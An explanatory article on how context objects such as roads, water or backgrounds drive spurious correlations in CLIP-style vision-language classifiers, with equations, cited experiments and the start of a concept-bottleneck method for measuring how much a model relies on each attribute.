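# Spurious correlations in vision-language classifiers: how context objects drive recognition and how to measure their influence

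## How these models classify, and what makes a context object a spurious cue

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on pictures and text together. The most widely studied kind gives a score to any pairing of a picture with a piece of text. To use it as a classifier, one writes a short description of each category, scores the picture against each description, and chooses the category with the highest score. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the standard example, and people now also use its name for later models with the same design.

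These classifiers often respond to things that accompany an object. A road can raise the score for "freight truck", and a fork can raise the score for "apple pie". Such a link is a spurious correlation when it holds in one collection of pictures but may not hold in another. The problem is older than CLIP. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels that associated green pasture with cows and failed on cows standing on sandy beaches. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. Both networks could score well on test pictures from the same source as their training pictures, so ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

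### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase or sentence into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the model received a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every picture to every text, about a billion combinations. Training then adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored high and the mismatched ones scored low. This trained the model to pick the matching text for each picture in the batch and the matching picture for each text.

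Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If both vectors have length one, the cosine is their dot product, as *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) notes.

Zero-shot classification reuses this machinery with no labelled examples of the task. Write φ_I(x) for the vector of picture x and φ_T(t_c) for the vector of the text describing category c. The score is

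$$s(x,c)=\frac{\phi_I(x)\cdot\phi_T(t_c)}{\|\phi_I(x)\|\,\|\phi_T(t_c)\|}$$

and a function called the softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(x,c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s(x,k)/\tau\big)}$$

The prediction is the category with the largest value. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in score change the percentages. CLIP learned τ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped its effect so that it never multiplied the scores by more than 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the rule with a factor of 100, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01.

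The temperature matters a good deal for what follows. Dividing one category's percentage by another's gives the odds between them, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\exp\left(\frac{s(x,a)-s(x,b)}{\tau}\right)$$

At τ = 0.01, a label whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability, and one that is 0.03 higher gets about 20 times. Anything in the picture that shifts the cosine by a few hundredths can therefore change which label the model picks.

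Classification is also more accurate when the text is a sentence rather than a bare category name, because internet captions are seldom one word long and names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and that averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without training on its labels.

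The image encoder produces one vector for the whole picture, so road, sky and cargo all affect it, and this rule has no step that separates the object from them. The training texts don't single out the object either. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PerceptionCLIP* that captions typically describe colour, style and background along with the object.

In an invented example, a model chooses between two categories, "freight truck" and "container ship", at a temperature of 0.01. A picture of a truck on a road scores 0.27 for the truck text and 0.25 for the ship text. The difference of 0.02 gives odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so the model assigns "freight truck" a probability of 88%. When the same truck is photographed on the deck of a ferry, the truck score falls to 0.260 and the ship score rises to 0.265. The probability of "freight truck" drops to 38%, and the model classifies the picture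 as "container ship".

The truck is the same in both pictures, and its label's score dropped by only 0.01. The rival label's score changed more, rising by 0.015 because of the sea and the steel deck. Together the two shifts cut the odds of the truck label against its rival by a factor of about 12.

### Adapting the model with a few labelled pictures

Users with some labelled pictures can improve on zero-shot classification through few-shot adaptation, which adjusts a small part of the model on a few examples per category, often 16, and leaves the rest frozen. Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written words around the category name with vectors learned from the examples. An adapter is a small extra layer that modifies the encoders' output. Low-rank tuning, or LoRA, adds a compact correction to the encoders' weights. According to *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), such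 methods adjust roughly 1% of the parameters.

Training on a few labelled examples per category improves accuracy. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on the 11 datasets that form the field's common benchmark. Zero-shot CLIP averages 65.1%. CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, reaches 67.6% with one example per category and 80.0% with 16. A low-rank method reaches 83.0% with 16. The paper's own method, plain logistic regression on frozen features from PE-Core-L, a much stronger 2025 encoder, reaches 87.1% with one example and 91.4% with 16.

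A classifier trained on only a few examples can also learn the wrong concept. Radford and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features needed four examples per category, on average, to match the zero-shot classifier. Their explanation is that a category name specifies the concept directly, whereas a single picture contains many concepts, any of which might be the intended one. For example, a photograph of a truck on a road, taken on an overcast afternoon, fits the labels "truck", "road" and "overcast afternoon" equally well.

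Bensaid and colleagues put a number on this trade. In their model, the pictures of a category scatter around an unknown centre, and the category's name gives a second, imprecise reading of where that centre lies. The best estimate of the centre is then

$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa}$$

where x̄ is the average of the n labelled pictures, t is the vector of the name, and κ is the number of pictures that the name is worth. For CLIP the best value was 4. At 16 examples the name's share is thus 4/20, or 20%, and the pictures supply the other 80%. If most of those 16 trucks stand on roads, the road goes into the average with them.

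Other methods guide adaptation with attributes, short phrases that name something visible. For example, "a photo of a hen" might become "a photo of a hen, which has two legs". Only t_c changes in the prediction formula. It now combines the category name with phrases from an attribute pool, the full list collected for all categories in the task. Some methods ask a language model to write the phrases, while others search a fixed vocabulary for words that fit the training pictures. Researchers hope that attributes such as wheels and handles will carry over to unfamiliar categories better than category names do. Tian and colleagues checked such pools by hand and found that under 7% of the attributes described the surroundings. When asked what a mountain bike looks like, a language model had listed trees and a road as well as wheels, a handle and a basket.

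### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

An in-distribution test uses new pictures from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses pictures that differ from them systematically. For models adapted on ImageNet, the usual choices are four variants: ImageNetV2 (a fresh collection made by nearly the same procedure), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs selected because they defeated earlier networks). Bensaid and colleagues give these accuracies, in per cent, the adapted models having had 16 examples per category:

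| Classifier | ImageNet | Mean of the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| CLIP with CoOp | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| CLIP with logistic regression | 72.1 | 58.5 |
| PE-Core-L with logistic regression | 84.7 | 82.8 |

Adaptation gained CLIP about five points on the dataset it was adapted to and one or two on the others. The two columns are not strictly comparable, since ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 categories, and a drawing differs from a photograph in far more than its background. A gap in this table is evidence of fragility in general, but attributing it to context objects would require further tests.

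Radford and colleagues had earlier found a stronger form of the same pattern. When they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features on the full ImageNet training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly, with a loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. They asked whether the gain came mainly from "exploiting spurious correlations" and said they did not know. Zero-shot CLIP had appeared much more robust, closing up to 75% of the usual gap between ImageNet and the shifted sets. This is expected, since a model cannot learn the peculiarities of a dataset it never trained on. But they note in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation that its pretraining data and the test data share. One example is the correlation between trucks and roads, which is present in nearly all photo collections.

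Another common test splits a dataset's categories into base categories, which supply the labelled examples, and new categories, which appear only at test time. In one bad case, Tian and colleagues report that a prompt-tuning method called CoCoOp raised CLIP's accuracy on pictures of aircraft models from 27.2% to 33.4% for the base categories but lowered it from 36.3% to 23.7% for the new ones. This loss is not inevitable, since the same method improved accuracy on both groups in ImageNet.

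### Core attributes, spurious attributes and context cues

The commonly used definitions of core and spurious attributes come from Singla and Feizi. Core attributes are visual features that are "always a part of the object definition". Spurious attributes, such as fingers for the category "band aid", are likely to co-occur with the object but are not part of it.

They needed several attempts to word the questionnaire. At first they told crowd workers that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable with its legs out of view. The final questionnaire dropped removability and asked whether the highlighted region showed part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority decided. Across 232 ImageNet categories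 with five features each, they judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later extended this to all 1,000 categories and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000. These features were spread over 357 categories, and in 15 of those categories all five features were spurious.

The word "spurious" runs together four properties that are worth keeping apart:

- Separateness: the thing is not part of the object. This depends only on the object and on what people mean by its name.
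- Co-occurrence: the thing turns up with the object more often than with other categories. This is a fact about a collection of pictures.
- Reliance: the thing changes the model's scores. This is a fact about one model.
- Harm: the model makes more mistakes when the co-occurrence changes. This is a fact about a model together with a particular set of test pictures.

A context cue here is anything outside the object that the model relies on as evidence for a category. An attribute is spurious if it is separate from the object but co-occurs with it, and the model relies on the attribute to classify the object. Whether a spurious attribute also does harm has to be tested, and most of the dispute in this field is about how much harm it does.

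A context object can have one of these properties without the others. A coffee cup that happens to stand beside one laptop has only separateness. A feature can also co-occur with a class without the classifier relying on it much. Singla and Feizi added noise to the region of each spurious feature and counted how many correct answers a standard ResNet-50, an older image-only network, lost. With noise on a feature that workers had judged spurious for "bullet train", the network lost one correct answer in 65 pictures, compared with 32 in 65 for one of the features they judged spurious for "soup bowl". The workers judged both features spurious because their questionnaire covered only separateness. Tian and colleagues also check for reliance, in a second step that keeps a non-core attribute only if it has a high weight in a simplified model of the classifier's decisions.

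A model can also rely on a spurious cue without harm. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its own flame. The flame is not part of the stick, but it is the best evidence in the picture. By contrast, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found in *Spuriosity Rankings* that although models usually do worse when a category's typical cue is missing, for some categories they do worse when it is present, because the cue is stronger evidence for a rival category.

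### When context is sound evidence

It would be a mistake to treat every use of context as a fault, and a short calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a user sorts pictures into trucks and container ships, equally common. A road appears in 80% of the truck pictures and 10% of the ship pictures. The objects are far away and blurred, so the outline is weak evidence: it looks truck-like in two thirds of the truck pictures and one third of the ship pictures. Write o for the outline and c for the surroundings. If the two vary independently within each category, Bayes' rule gives

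$$\frac{P(\text{truck}\mid o,c)}{P(\text{ship}\mid o,c)}=\frac{P(\text{truck})}{P(\text{ship})}\times\frac{P(o\mid\text{truck})}{P(o\mid\text{ship})}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{truck})}{P(c\mid\text{ship})}$$

Each of the last two fractions is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence appears with a truck than with a ship. A truck-like outline has a ratio of 2 and a road has a ratio of 8. Together they give odds of 16 to 1 for truck, or a probability of 94%, compared with 67% from the outline alone. A truck-like outline with no road gives odds of 2 × (0.2/0.9) = 0.44, or 31%. With these numbers the surroundings always outweigh the outline, so the best classifier predicts truck when there is a road and ship when there isn't. It is right on 80% of trucks and 90% of ships, or 85% overall. A classifier that used only outlines would be right 67% of the time, 18 points lower.

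Suppose the same classifier is used on a ferry company's archive, where trucks mostly stand on decks and only 10% of the truck pictures show a road. Roads are now equally common in both categories, so their true likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't help tell trucks from ships. But the classifier still multiplies the odds of a truck by 8 when it finds a road and by 0.22 when it doesn't. It correctly classifies 10% of the trucks and 90% of the ships, an average of 50%, which is no better than chance and worse than using outlines alone. The trucks look the same as before, and the classifier's inference was valid, but it relies on an outdated estimate of how often truck pictures show a road.

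The danger is smaller when the object is large and sharp. Its own likelihood ratio might then be 1,000, and the odds would still be 222 to 1 without a road. An ideal reasoner therefore relies on context mostly when the object is small, blurred or half hidden. Singla and Feizi's formal version of their definition likewise assumes that once the core attributes are known, the spurious ones carry no further information about the label. They call that version "incomplete" because other factors may link the spurious attributes to the label in practice. It also assumes that the core attributes are fully visible, but the matchstick example shows that they may not be.

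CLIP combines everything in the picture into a single score for each label, whereas an ideal reasoner would keep each piece of evidence separate. A likelihood ratio of 8 corresponds to a cosine lead of about 0.02 at the usual temperature, which is mixed in with the other evidence. A user who knows that the next thousand photographs come from a ferry therefore cannot adjust how much the road counts. Training also does not guarantee that the model gives a road less weight when the truck is in plain view.

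People also use scene context. Drawing on a standard neuroscience textbook, An and colleagues say that human vision first registers simple properties such as colour and orientation, then works out the layout and separates foreground from background, and only then recognises objects. Someone who notices that a photograph is upside down allows for it. So the reasonable complaint against a classifier is that it fails to discount odd context, though a person may fail in the same way with a brief or blurry view.

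### Hard cases for the definition

An object is spurious only in relation to a particular category. A plate is spurious for pie because a pie taken off its plate is still a pie. Tian and colleagues' automatic procedure lists "plates", "fork" and "tablecloth" as spurious for apple pie. It also lists "dining car", which seems less likely to appear regularly with pies and may reflect a chance feature of a few training pictures. But "plate" is also an ImageNet category, and a plate is not spurious for that category. Similarly, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a single feature, probably mountains, that was spurious for ibex, ski and marmot but core for valley and volcano.

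Rails are a harder case because a train cannot run without them, but they are not part of the train. A locomotive on display in a museum hall is still a locomotive, and the questionnaire's wording makes the rails a separate object. The workers' instructions were at least as strict about other objects: a branch is not part of the bird on it, a baby is not part of a bassinet, and graffiti is not part of the freight car it covers. Reliance on rails is hard to detect because trains almost always appear with them. A model that relied on rails would lose little accuracy on pictures of trains, since an ordinary test set would contain few trains off the track. Its more likely mistake would be to classify an empty track as a train.

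The phrase "part of the object definition" is ambiguous for a fireboat. It can mean part of the object or part of what a dictionary says about it. Sea and lake are not parts of a boat, and Tian and colleagues count both as spurious attributes on which CLIP relies heavily for this category. Yet any dictionary entry for a fireboat will imply water, and Singla and Feizi's workers had the dictionary definition in front of them as they judged. A fireboat in dry dock is still a fireboat, which favours the stricter reading, on which only parts count. But that reading also makes the jets from its water cannon spurious, and a classifier told to ignore them would lose good evidence, because they distinguish a fireboat from a tug better than most of its parts do.

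Some categories don't name an object, so their spurious cues can't be defined as things outside the object. "Lakeside" and "sandbar" are places, yet the workers found spurious features for both. The 11-dataset benchmark also includes close-up textures and satellite images of land use. Tian and colleagues report spurious attributes in 43% of the texture pictures, which is hard to interpret when the category is something like "striped".

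An object's surroundings also vary between datasets. Vehicles have headlights and wheels in every dataset, but, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, they may appear on a highway in one and in a parking lot in another. A list of spurious attributes made for one dataset may therefore be wrong for another, so their method needs sample images from the dataset being studied, not just a category name.

The category name "mountain bike" itself contains a context word. A mountain behind the bicycle is not part of it, and Tian and colleagues list "mountain" among the category's spurious attributes, along with trees, road and swamp. But the text encoder receives the word "mountain" whenever someone asks for a mountain bike, so the resulting text vector is probably closer to pictures of mountains than the vector for "bicycle" is, even apart from where people photograph such bikes. Deleting "mountain"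 from the list of attributes does not remove this influence, and deleting it from the name changes the category.

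## How a context object becomes tied to a category

A name like "mountain bike" includes the context word, but most ties between an object and its surroundings are less obvious. Pretraining can create them, because web pictures mostly show objects in their usual places. The text encoder can carry them, so that "a photo of a camel" already matches a picture of an empty desert. A language model can add them by listing "road" among the attributes of a bicycle, and the few labelled pictures used for adaptation can add more. Experiments show that training on skewed sets of pictures creates such ties. The claim that web pretraining does the same on a large scale rests more on inference, as does the explanation of why language models list scenery.

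### Pretraining on web pictures and captions

During pretraining, CLIP learns to pick the right caption for each picture out of a large batch. Suppose most trucks in the training pictures are on roads. A picture with a road is then more likely to have a caption that mentions a truck, even if no caption mentions a road. Relying on the road improves the training score, and nothing in the objective penalizes it.

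Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about a much simplified model. It has two equally common categories, y = 1 and y = −1, and describes each picture by two numbers:

$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{spu}}\,a,\ \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p_{\text{spu}}$$

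The invariant feature z_inv represents the object, whose link to the category never changes. The spurious feature z_spu represents the background, which is of type a = 1 or a = −1 (say, road or sea) and matches the category with probability p_spu. The two features vary around their averages by σ_inv and σ_spu, respectively. The object's signal has strength 1, and the background's has strength μ_spu.

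The same two numbers, plus noise, generate both the picture and its caption. Each encoder is a single matrix, W_I for pictures and W_T for text. Writing s_ij for the similarity of picture i to caption j, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|W_I^{\top}W_T\|_F^2$$

The sum falls when true pairs score higher than mismatched ones, and the last term stops the weights from growing without limit. The loss is called "linearised" because it uses the score differences directly instead of passing them through a softmax.

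With enough data, the product of the two matrices that minimises this loss is proportional to the covariance between picture features and caption features, that is, to how far they rise and fall together. If the label text names only the object, the score of label ŷ is then proportional to

$$\hat y\,\big[(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)\,z_{\text{inv}}+\mu_{\text{spu}}(2p_{\text{spu}}-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}\big]$$

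The background has its own weight in this score, even though the text doesn't mention it. That weight is zero only when p_spu is one half, that is, when the background carries no information about the category.

The theorem assumes that p_spu is close to 1, that the object feature scatters more than the background feature, and that

$$\mu_{\text{spu}}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2}{2}\ \ge\ 1$$

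If σ_inv is 1, for example, the background's signal must be at least one and a half times as strong as the object's. Under these conditions the model misclassifies about half or more of the pictures whose background contradicts their category, and does well on the others. The published proof gives the background's weight as 2μ_spu p_spu − 1, which matches the paper's definitions only when μ_spu is 1, so the proof's exact error bounds are doubtful. The formula above uses the weight that follows from the definitions, and the same conditions still lead to an error of about half or more.

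The formula also shows how the context object's tie to the category strengthens as their correlation increases. The figures below assume unlimited training data and the invented values σ_inv = 1, σ_spu = 0.5 and μ_spu = 1.5.

| Share of training pictures with the matching background | Errors when the background matches | Errors when it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 5% | 38% |
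| 99% | 2% | 54% |

In the last row, the model misclassifies about 3% of pictures like those it trained on, but it would misclassify 16% if it used only the object. The background is therefore good evidence as long as new pictures resemble the training set.

The model is much simpler than CLIP. It has only two features, while CLIP's encoders are deep networks that extract many. Its linearised loss also counts all wrong captions equally, whereas CLIP's real loss puts most weight on those that are hardest to rule out. Harder comparisons could push a network towards the object or towards finer details of the background, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

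The near-perfect correlation is another strong assumption. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, an open collection of web pictures and captions, for 44 kinds of animal and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches for each. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. They compared these counts with a CLIP model's accuracy on CounterAnimal, their set of animal photographs sorted by background. For 36 of the animals, the model had been more accurate on the more common of two backgrounds. For seven, it had been more accurate on the rarer one. Arctic foxes, for example, appeared slightly more often on grass than on snow, but the model did better with snow. The counts are consistent with the pretraining explanation but don't prove it, because the model had trained on a smaller LAION collection and some backgrounds may simply make an animal easier to see.

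### What happens when the correlation is planted

To check the theorem, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of everyday object on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of each category's pictures had the same background colour, and the rest had one of ten others. In the shifted test set, each category appeared on eight colours other than its main training colour. They fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models with CLIP's own objective, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and the background colour. For comparison, they trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

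| Training | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, shifted | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Captions naming the object | 95.7 | 0.8 | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Captions naming object and colour | 94.1 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4 | 5.3 | 94.8 | 1.3 |

Random guessing among nine categories would give 11% accuracy, so a model that scores below 2% must be relying on the colour. The tie between colour and category came from fine-tuning, since the models that were not fine-tuned lost less than two points when the colours changed. It formed even though a fifth of the training pictures did not fit the pattern.

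Accuracy on shifted colours fell further when the training captions named the colour, as in "in red background", even though the model could have tied the colour to those words instead of to the object's name. The simplified model predicts that such captions won't help, though not that they will hurt, because the background has the same weight in the score for an object-only text whether or not the training captions mention it.

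A poor text encoder might still have been the cause, so Wang and colleagues replaced the captions with exact codes for the digit and the colour in a further test on coloured handwritten digits. They used two categories and varied how often each cue agreed with the label. When the digit's shape agreed in 90% of the training pictures and the colour in 75%, accuracy on pictures with mostly reversed colours was 82%. When the colour was the more reliable cue, by the same margin, accuracy fell to 16%. Ordinary supervised training gave 80% and 17%. This similarity is not very surprising, because exact codes turn the contrastive objective into two classification tasks, one for digits and one for colours.

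This is good evidence that CLIP's objective doesn't protect a model from a skewed training set. It is weaker evidence about what happened in pretraining, where the captions were far more varied and few cues were as simple as a colour. A more direct test would be to pretrain two models from scratch on collections that differ only in how often objects appear in their usual places.

### Context in the text encoder

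In the simplified model, scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so they don't change with which encoder links truck to road. The source of the link matters in practice because a user can reword a label but usually has no control over the picture.

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, looked for context in the text vectors. They argue that the vector for "a photo of a dog" should ideally describe only the dog, but might also represent the lawn because people often photograph dogs outdoors. To test this, they collected 800 to 1,000 pictures of each of several animals and landscapes, and compared each short text only with pictures that did not show the thing it named.

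The text "a photo of a camel" was closer to pictures of deserts without camels than to pictures of pastures, and "a photo of a cow" was closer to pictures of pastures without cows. The same pattern held for polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests, and also when the text named the landscape and the picture showed the animal. Dogs, the original example, showed no comparable gap between forests and deserts, as one would expect of an animal that lives wherever people do. Neither landscape is a lawn, though, so this result doesn't settle the original suspicion about dogs and lawns.

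Dai and Joshi conclude that context has contaminated the text vectors. Their similarity scores alone cannot establish this, because every score compares a text vector with an image vector. The text encoder may place "camel" near deserts, or the image encoder may give an empty desert a vector similar to that of a camel image. Comparing the text vector for "camel" with those for "desert" and "pasture" would test the text encoder separately.

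Another of their experiments, which addresses the question more directly, used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Before classifying each picture, they removed the part of its vector that pointed in the direction of a "background" vector. Without this step, a zero-shot CLIP model with a vision transformer scored 35.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. The score rose to 54.8% when the background vector came from a random photograph of the right kind of scene, but fell to 17.5% when it came from the text "a photo of land" or "a photo of waterbody".

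A text vector that contained only the background should have helped. More specific texts, such as "a photo of forest", did help, raising the figure to 46.6%, but photographs of the same scenes raised it further, to 57.9%. So the text vectors are at least a poor match for the backgrounds they name, perhaps because they contain traces of other things or because the two encoders represent the same scene differently.

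### Purple lemons: a related failure

CLIP can also attach a property to the wrong object in a picture. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a lemon beside an eggplant and asked for the lemon's colour. It chose "purple". They call this tendency concept association bias.

They repeated the test on 494 pictures, each showing two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, and gave CLIP five colours to choose from. When a picture contained a single object, CLIP named its colour correctly 93% of the time. With two objects, it was right 1% of the time and gave the other object's colour 93% of the time. The objects' arrangement and relative size made almost no difference.

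Yamada and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP treats both picture and text as a "bag of concepts", without recording which property belongs to which object. In a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour. The word "purple" partly accounts for the eggplant, because the two concepts are closely associated, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does. The preference for the other object's colour largely disappeared when the researchers used objects in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP then gave the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time.

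To compare models, they define a score from the share of answers that name the other object's colour, A_other, and the share that are right, A_right:

$$\text{CAB}=\frac{A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{right}}+1}{2}$$

A score of 1 means the model always gives the other object's colour, and 0 means it is always right. CLIP scored 0.96. BLIP, a model trained with several objectives at once, scored 0.90 when it answered by matching vectors, as CLIP does, and 0.52 when it answered by generating a caption. OFA, which learned only by generating text, scored 0.11. The ordering suggests that the training objective matters, although these models differ in other ways too.

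The purple lemon and the truck on the road both depend on learned associations, and in both cases the model scores the whole picture. A background cue changes which object the model recognises, because the background and the object have often appeared together. With the lemon, however, the model can recognise both foods and still give one the other's colour. This error needs only the link between purple and eggplants, even if lemons have never appeared with purple things, so removing every spurious correlation between objects and scenes from the training data would not be enough to prevent the error.

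### Attributes suggested by a language model

Attribute-based methods can add context objects to the label's description. If the attribute list for "mountain bike" includes "trees" and "road", the text vector represents both a bicycle and a scene, which can raise the label's score for pictures of that scene. This step requires no training on skewed pictures.

Tian and colleagues examined the attribute lists behind two such methods on four datasets. On average, 6.1% of the attributes were spurious in ArGue, which gets them from a language model, and 5.7% in CPL, which gets them from a vocabulary search. They then tried to improve ArGue's lists with instructions such as "Only focus on ___ itself", testing three wordings in two positions, but the spurious share fell only to 5.8%. The researchers judged which attributes were spurious themselves, using five pictures per category with heat maps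 of the model's attention, and with help from Wikipedia and ChatGPT.

Direct observation therefore shows that such words get into the lists, but the reason is conjecture. Tian and colleagues suggest that people describing a complex object often dwell on the scene around it, and that language models have learned to do the same from their training text. The source is clearer for vocabulary searches, since a word such as "road" suits the training pictures if they contain roads.

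But a word in the list doesn't necessarily influence the prediction. Tian and colleagues point to earlier work in which replacing attributes with random sequences sometimes lowered accuracy only slightly. In their own tests, however, removing the context words improved accuracy on new categories, which suggests that at least some of the words had an effect.

### The labelled pictures

Few-shot adaptation can also tie a context object to a category, because the labelled examples show the surroundings along with the object. Tian and colleagues measured how many pictures in each of the 11 benchmark datasets contain at least one attribute that their automatic procedure marked as spurious.

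| Dataset | Categories | Pictures with a spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 73.54% |
| UCF101 | human actions | 71.57% |
| StanfordCars | car models | 69.92% |
| Flowers102 | flowers | 63.50% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 varied categories | 62.48% |
| Caltech101 | varied objects | 58.22% |
| Food101 | dishes | 54.59% |
| SUN397 | scenes | 52.20% |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 47.97% |
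| EuroSAT | land use from satellites | 47.90% |
| DTD | textures | 42.68% |

If the labelled examples resemble the rest of the dataset, about 10 of 16 ImageNet pictures per category would contain such an attribute. The strength of the tie depends on how unevenly an attribute is spread across the categories, which the table doesn't measure, so a high share alone doesn't mean a strong tie. For example, a sofa may appear behind most of the pets, but if it appears equally often with every breed, it doesn't help to tell a beagle from a pug.

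Small samples also spread contexts unevenly across categories by chance. Suppose a dataset has 100 categories, and half the pictures in each were taken outdoors. In a random sample of 16 pictures per category, about eight categories would be at least three-quarters indoors or three-quarters outdoors. With four pictures per category, more than 60 would be. A classifier fitted to such a sample could learn a link between place and category that doesn't exist in the full dataset.

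The experimental evidence for this route is fairly strong, because experimenters can add a correlation to the training data that pretraining could not have supplied. ColoredCOCO did this, but with fine-tuning rather than the light adjustments typical of few-shot methods. Tian and colleagues ran a similar test on three prompt-tuning methods. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour in training, then shuffled the colours in the test. The three methods scored between 72% and 76%. After extra training that taught the models to distinguish the digits from their background colours, they scored between 85% and 88%, so the added correlation probably caused a good part of the original error.

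Training on labelled pictures can also weaken a tie that the model already has. Tian and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on its image features. On Waterbirds, the classifier raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 25.7% to 65.9%. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the usual task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. There, the classifier raised average accuracy from 71.9% to 94.7% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 62.1% to 28.3%. Training with labels therefore improved average accuracy on both datasets, but it weakened the tie on Waterbirds and strengthened it on CelebA.

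## Weighing each attribute with a concept bottleneck

A list of things that accompany trucks does not show which of them a classifier relies on. To estimate this, Tian and colleagues use a concept bottleneck, a classifier that first scores a picture on named attributes, such as "wheels" and "road", and then predicts the category from those scores alone. For each attribute and category, it learns an attribute weight that sets how strongly the attribute counts towards that category. Their procedure, Spurious Attribute Probing, marks an attribute as spurious if it has a high weight but is not part of the object.

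### From named attributes to a prediction

Early concept bottlenecks needed people to label the training pictures with every concept they showed. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used existing models instead. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each category, and a smaller language model cut them into short phrases. A selection step kept 50 phrases per category by default, favouring those that matched pictures of only a few categories and that together covered varied information. CLIP then scored how well each picture matched each phrase.

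The final stage multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each category. With one labelled picture per category, this bottleneck averaged 63.4% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. With 16 pictures per category, it was slightly less accurate than the linear classifier, at 79.1% compared with 81.5%. So a classifier can classify images using named attributes with little loss of accuracy, and anyone can look up which attributes have the largest weights.

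### The steps of Spurious Attribute Probing

The procedure starts with a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Tian and colleagues show GPT-4V labelled pictures of a category and ask three questions, each in several wordings. They ask for all the visual cues in the photo, then whether the listed items are part of the object being classified, and then for a detailed description of that object. For a truck, the first answer might list wheels, a cargo box, a road and trees. The second would separate out the road and trees as non-core attributes, and the third would add core attributes such as headlights.

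The researchers discard badly formatted answers and remove near-duplicates, for example by keeping either "ice surface" or "glacier" at random.

At this stage the road is only known to be separate from the truck, and it may have been in the pictures by chance. The second step therefore builds a concept bottleneck from the attributes of all categories. Write e_j for the text vector of attribute j. The score of picture x on that attribute is the dot product

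$$g_j(x)=\phi_I(x)\cdot e_j$$

and the bottleneck predicts category c with probability

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_j W_{cj}\,g_j(x)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\sum_j W_{kj}\,g_j(x)\big)}$$

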